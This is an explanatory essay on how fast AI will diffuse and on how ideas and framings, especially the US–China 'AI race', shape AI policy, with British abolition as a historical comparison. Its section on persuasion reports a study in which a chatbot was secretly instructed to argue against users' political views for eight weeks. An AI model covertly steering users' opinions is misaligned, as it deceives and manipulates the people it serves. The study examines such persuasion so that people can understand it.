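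People who expect AI to spread quickly can point to Epoch AI's finding, in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a product available to hundreds of millions of people isn't the same as diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Both sides can be right, because one is describing how many people use AI and the other how much they use it.

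Some of the evidence for slow adoption is weaker now. The figures in Narayanan's slides are from 2024, and by early 2026 American workers were using AI for 5.2 percent of their hours, above the top of the range in the slides. The guide also says that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one. But it adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Use had been low because people had to pick the model from a menu, rather than because they needed years to change their habits.

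Better evidence comes from more serious work. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11 percent of doctors in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys predate today's models, but professional rules and legal liability should matter most for this kind of use. Everyday life has also changed little. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error" there, and thinks society now resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions.

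The best argument for fast adoption is based on what AI will be able to do, not how many people have tried it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. If it can, a firm could hand work to agents without waiting for its staff to learn anything, or a new firm staffed mostly by agents could take its customers.

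This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when the obstacle is skill or habit and competitors are free to enter. It is less serious when the obstacle is a rule or the time it takes to observe a result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of new drugs in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety. Governments could shorten some trials, which the three of them would like to see, but doctors would still have to wait to learn whether a drug has harmful effects after two years.

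In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The guide says their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But the team also found rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results. A lot of AI research consists of such tasks, for example making code run faster, so agents could speed up the field well before they can write a good paper.

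Forecasters who can't decide between these views shouldn't simply average them. If one implies that AI will do 10 percent of a country's office work in 2030 and the other 70 percent, a forecast of 40 percent describes a future that neither side expects. It is better to give both figures, with a probability for each, and to change the probabilities as evidence comes in. Several observations would help:

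- *Share of work.* If AI's share of American working hours, or better still of completed work, doubles every year until 2029, that favours speed. If it stays below about 10 percent while models keep improving, that favours Narayanan and Kapoor.
- *Firms without experts.* If small firms with no technical staff soon use agents as heavily as software companies do, AI is replacing the skills that used to limit diffusion. A lasting gap would suggest that people still have to learn and reorganise first.
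- *Regulated work.* Slow diffusion predicts years of delay between an AI system matching doctors at a task and hospitals relying on it. A fall in that delay from years to months in several countries would be strong evidence against it.
- *New firms.* If firms run mostly by agents take large shares of established markets, older organisations' slowness will no longer hold back the economy as a whole.

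Narayanan would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The assistant would have to handle varied tasks reliably for ordinary people who had done nothing to set it up, so a product launch alone wouldn't meet the condition.

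## How much AI strategy should rely on ideas and framings

Governments, companies and nonprofits that want to influence AI can try to change incentives, for example through subsidies, limits on chip exports or liability rules. They can also try to change what people believe, often by promoting a framing, which is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations prominent. Calling AI development a race is one example. Spreading an idea costs far less than building a data centre, but it may achieve little if the people in charge gain from carrying on as before. Those who think ideas can overcome such interests often cite the abolition of the British slave trade.

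### Why Britain ended its slave trade

In the 1790s British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other country's, usually over 30,000 a year. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for the ban. He argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies declined after the American Revolution. Their planters grew more sugar than they could sell and relied on tariffs against cheaper foreign sugar, which annoyed merchants and manufacturers who wanted free trade. If Williams is right, abolitionists won because few powerful people still needed the slave trade.

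The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable. The Caribbean colonies had a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than before the American Revolution. Britain had also captured Trinidad and several Dutch colonies in South America, which had plenty of land for new plantations, so a Parliament that cared only about money would have expanded the slave trade.

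Drescher's argument is stronger, but the economic picture was mixed. The historian David Ryden has since argued that sugar prices fell sharply after 1799 and that many planters were in serious trouble by 1807. Planters on the older islands could gain from a ban, because it would stop their rivals in the new colonies from buying enslaved workers. These divisions among planters probably made abolition easier. But a glut of sugar doesn't explain why Parliament ended the trade for good instead of restricting it for a few years.

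The campaigners also needed political skill. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the main abolition committee in 1787, and by 1792 about 400,000 people had signed petitions. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition that year, but the Lords stalled, and war with France made any reform look dangerous. To get around this, the lawyer James Stephen helped draft a bill in 1806 that banned British traders from supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a war measure and said little about humanity. It ended perhaps two-thirds of the British slave trade, and a year later the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the trade entirely.

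Stephen's framing worked because it gave members of Parliament who cared mostly about beating France a reason to vote for the bill, without changing what they wanted.

### Could it have gone differently?

Many Britons disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution led them to organise. British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade was a way to show that its empire still had moral standing. Evangelical Christians also hoped that a popular cause would win respect for their other plans to reform the nation's morals.

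In Brown's account, ideas were important, but believing that slavery was wrong wasn't enough. People also needed a reason to act on that belief, and part of the reason was reputation, which is an incentive. Brown suggests that abolition would have been much harder if the American colonies had stayed in the British Empire, since planters in Virginia and South Carolina could have allied with those in Jamaica.

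In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral values can be contingent, meaning they could easily have turned out differently and stayed that way. He thinks history could have led to a world with modern technology and legal slavery. If so, people who change a society's values early enough may affect it for centuries.

The Dutch case supports his argument. The Dutch were rich, Protestant and commercial, much like the British, but they had no mass movement against slavery. They gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Industrial economies can also use forced labour, as those of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did.

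The British campaign wasn't the only route to abolition, since Denmark had passed a ban on the slave trade in 1792 and the United States passed one in the same month as Britain. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. The date of abolition and Britain's part in it look contingent. It is much harder to say whether slavery would still be legal in rich countries without the British campaign, because two more centuries would have given other movements many chances to succeed.

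### How AI became a race

People began to describe AI as a race between countries well before chatbots were popular. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both a real race and talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes in strategy, such as competition for scarce researchers. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage cooperation.

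Their warning had little visible effect on American politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, describes how companies and officials took up the idea:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, used China's progress to argue for more research money, a fivefold increase in military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
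- In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some officials later came to fear that whichever country first built AI with general human-level abilities would gain a permanent advantage.
- In 2025 the Trump administration used the race to argue for removing rules and exporting American AI as widely as possible.

The language has since become stronger. Lawfare, a site on national security law, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

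In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers presented the Great Divergence as a historical precedent for the AI race. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, takes its title from Pomeranz and cites him in its first footnote. The Council asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, compares countries' investment and computing power, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the race.

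The comparison makes the stakes sound larger than most of the paper's own figures do. Most of the studies it lists estimate that AI will raise output by between 1 and 45 percent, often over ten years. If the leading countries gained 45 percent and everyone else gained nothing, the ratio between their incomes would become 1.45 times as large. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio between incomes in Western countries and the rest became almost four times as large. AI that could do all human work might have a much bigger effect, but the Council of Economic Advisers mostly leaves that possibility aside.

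Pomeranz is also an odd authority to cite for framing AI development as a race. He emphasises coal and American land as causes of industrialisation, and nobody in 1750 was trying to industrialise first. His work supports the paper's attention to energy supply but gives no particular support to deregulation.

### Did the framing cause the policies?

The White House paper can't have caused the policies it praises, because Trump had already signed the tax law and the main executive orders in 2025. It is harder to tell whether the race framing in general caused them, because that framing predates most American AI policy.

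Companies certainly gained from invoking China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy analyst Samm Sacks told Transformer. OpenAI's advice to the government on its 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for weaker copyright limits on training data. In 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build general AI. One of them concluded that this was a sales pitch. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions a report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat.

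*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race persists because it suits companies and politicians. This explains why they repeat it, but they could gain from doing so even if it changed nobody's decision. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone worried about Chinese AI, so Zuckerberg's warning may have made little difference.

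People who accept the race framing don't all want the same policies. Nvidia opposes strict export controls and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) describes a paper in which the company warned that Chinese labs could nearly catch up if loopholes in the controls stayed open. The companies' businesses predict their positions better than their shared belief in a race does, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. However, Anthropic's leaders have also long worried about powerful AI.

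The 2022 chip controls are the best evidence that ideas had some influence of their own. The controls cost a powerful American industry sales, and they would probably have been much weaker if commercial interests had decided the matter. Transformer traces them to a small group of officials and researchers, some of whom had worked together at a Washington think tank. Several worried about AI's long-term dangers. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder also paid for some of the think tanks involved, which gives the publisher a stake in this history.

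The people who promoted the race framing then lost control of it. Under Trump it became an argument against safety rules, and in December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Anyone who wins support for a safety measure by calling AI a race should expect others to use the same framing to oppose later measures.

### Is there a race?

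The race framing would deserve more weight if it were accurate. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argues that China wants American chips because AI is already changing war and government, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. That is a fair reason to think the rivalry is real, and a country can gain military power from AI without declaring a race.

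But the two countries don't seem to be pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running several different AI races, including one for more efficient models. China's "AI Plus" plan doesn't mention human-level general AI. Some Chinese companies say they want to build it, but they have far less money and computing power than their American rivals.

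A mistaken belief in a race could also help start one. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the language about global dominance in the American plan made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China. But the damage hasn't been permanent, since Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments agreed to regular talks and a channel for AI incidents.

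### What framings do to opinions

We can't tell from history what American policy would have been without the race framing, but researchers can at least test how ordinary people respond to different descriptions of AI by randomly assigning who reads which one.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some first read a short text saying that AI can save energy, others read one saying that it uses enormous amounts, and a control group read nothing. Each text quoted either a scientist or a journalist. The table shows how much each group's average answer differed from the control group's.

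| | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs more than five times as much as it changed support for rules, with both measured on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive text's effect on support for rules could be due to chance. The positive text did raise support for subsidies, but both the text and the subsidies were about saving energy in buildings. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist was speaking. Brodeur and colleagues used a single survey, so they couldn't tell how long the effects lasted or whether anyone used AI less.

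In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each person read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs from an invented politician. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and could choose a petition to support on Change.org.

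Among participants given no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced it by about 3 points. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign, but about 3 percent did.

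Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in what policies they wanted. Elections and other news in between may have hidden a small effect, but a campaign would face the same problem. The researchers think such results help to explain why parties had said little about AI as of 2024. Parties couldn't yet tell which voters would gain or lose, and warning people about AI didn't seem to mobilise them. By the 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had helped to start a campaign group that raised over $100 million, so the companies at least no longer thought they could leave the subject alone.

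### Open and hidden persuasion by chatbots

A few paragraphs of text are a weak form of persuasion. A chatbot can answer objections, and its owner could instruct it to promote a view to millions of users without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both open and hidden persuasion.

Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot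 that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that people rarely talked about anything relevant. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This accounts for only part of the difference. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

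0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A remark or two in a chat about something else is apparently much less persuasive than a discussion of the subject. People in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

The large effect of open persuasion also calls for some caution, because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately afterwards. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations shrank to 0.10 after three weeks. And a company determined to persuade people could train its model to do so, which might work better than instructing it to.

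For AI strategy, the difference between the two methods matters more than either number. People change their minds when they spend time on an argument, but most won't spend that time on a policy question unless someone pays them. A minister's adviser who has to draft a rule will spend the time, so an argument that most of the public would ignore may still be worth making to the few dozen people working on a law. However, nobody has tested this in a comparable experiment, and officials also hear from lobbyists.

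### Changing opinion is not changing policy

Much of the public already wants what many safety campaigners want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People's choices therefore show how much each feature matters to them, even if they couldn't have said so.

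People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, but in China it was small enough to be due to chance. People in the two leading AI powers were the least keen on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. So opinions seem to depend partly on what a country stands to lose.

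American polls measure attitudes to the race more directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. So most voters accept the goal of the race but don't think safety rules should give way to it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, though it was funded by a campaign of artists and writers who want protection from AI.

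Federal policy has mostly gone the other way. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the American approach fits public preferences, including those of Americans, less well than any other major power's approach. They also find that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others do, and officials tend to come from this group.

A larger majority probably wouldn't change this by itself. Voters may prefer safety rules but choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, whereas a company that expects a bill to cost it billions will pay lobbyists to work on it for a year. Campaigners would benefit from knowing how many people would change their vote over AI, and in which districts, but a poll that makes people choose between two sentences doesn't measure that.

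### When effort on ideas pays

Arguments have the best chance when powerful people disagree or don't yet know what they want. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The race framing failed because governors and state attorneys general, many of them Republicans, objected to losing their powers, and senators had to respect that interest. State officials already wanted to keep their powers, so opponents of the ban only needed to explain how it would affect them.

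Ideas can also influence people who don't yet know where their interests lie. A hospital group that doesn't know whether AI will raise or lower its costs may support whichever liability rule seems sensible. Once it has bought a system and dismissed staff, it will know which rule it wants. Arguments about liability will therefore have more influence before most hospitals have bought AI than afterwards.

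Ideas also have more influence while someone is still writing the rules. The officials who drafted the chip controls had a wide choice of thresholds and exceptions, and few people outside the industry were paying attention. Even a defeat can be useful at this stage, as it was in California. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for powerful models, after opponents campaigned against it, warning that it would help China. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and campaigners who wrote down their proposals after the veto would have had something to offer them. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

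The third condition is that people can build the idea into an institution before attention fades. The effects in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had disappeared within about two months, and public enthusiasm for a cause seldom lasts for years. A law can last much longer, but some kinds are easier to undo than others. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, while repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

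A good institution also gives people a reason to defend it. After 1807 the Royal Navy paid its crews a bounty for every captive they freed, so even sailors who had no opinion about slavery gained from catching slave ships. For AI, a law that pays independent auditors or makes insurers liable for accidents would give people a similar interest in enforcement, which a statement of principles does not do.

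These conditions come from a handful of cases whose results are already known, so they can't give a probability of success, but they are more useful for choosing between projects. An organisation that can afford either a national advertising campaign or three lawyers who know export rules should usually hire the lawyers if a rule is due that year. If no rule is in preparation and every powerful group already has a settled position, it would probably do better to work on incentives, such as by making safety tests cheaper.

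### How pressure can undo the effort

Dafoe's argument about competition implies that rivalry will outweigh most efforts to steer AI through ideas and framings in the long run. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he says history isn't just the sum of what everyone tries to do, because a push in one direction can cause an equal push back. He points out that Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. He also thinks people exaggerate how much early choices determine which technology wins, since one option is often simply better.

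This could happen with AI. If one developer delays a model for six months of safety tests, customers may go to its rivals, and some of its researchers may follow. The rivals would then have more money for their next model. The delay would change which developer leads without slowing the technology, and the cautious developer would have less influence over the others.

Even abolition met this kind of resistance. After 1807, traders from other countries shipped about three million more Africans across the Atlantic, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariffs that had favoured sugar from Britain's own colonies, where slavery had ended. British shoppers then bought more sugar that enslaved people had grown in Cuba and Brazil, because they still wanted cheap sugar even though the belief that slavery was wrong hadn't disappeared.

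Still, Britain didn't reverse the ban. It could bear the losses because it had the strongest navy in the world and a fast-growing industrial economy. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. A weaker country might have given up, or lost its colonies to a rival without such a ban. So the leader in a competition has more room to act on its values than those behind it, at least while its lead is secure.

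The United States may have some of this room in AI. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that the country had about 74 percent of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters in May 2025. But Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A small gap makes slowing down alone riskier. It also makes giving up safety rules less likely to produce a lasting lead, which weakens the main argument for giving them up.

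Pressure from rivals is strongest where they can easily take over what someone else gives up. A developer gives up little by publishing a safety plan, so competitors gain almost nothing by refusing to publish their own. It would give up a great deal by halting the training of larger models, and a framing is unlikely to sustain a halt for long unless each side can check that the others have stopped too. Britain faced the same problem when it tried to end the slave trade. In 1817 it paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty that banned the trade and let naval officers search suspected ships, but smugglers still carried captives to Cuba for another fifty years.
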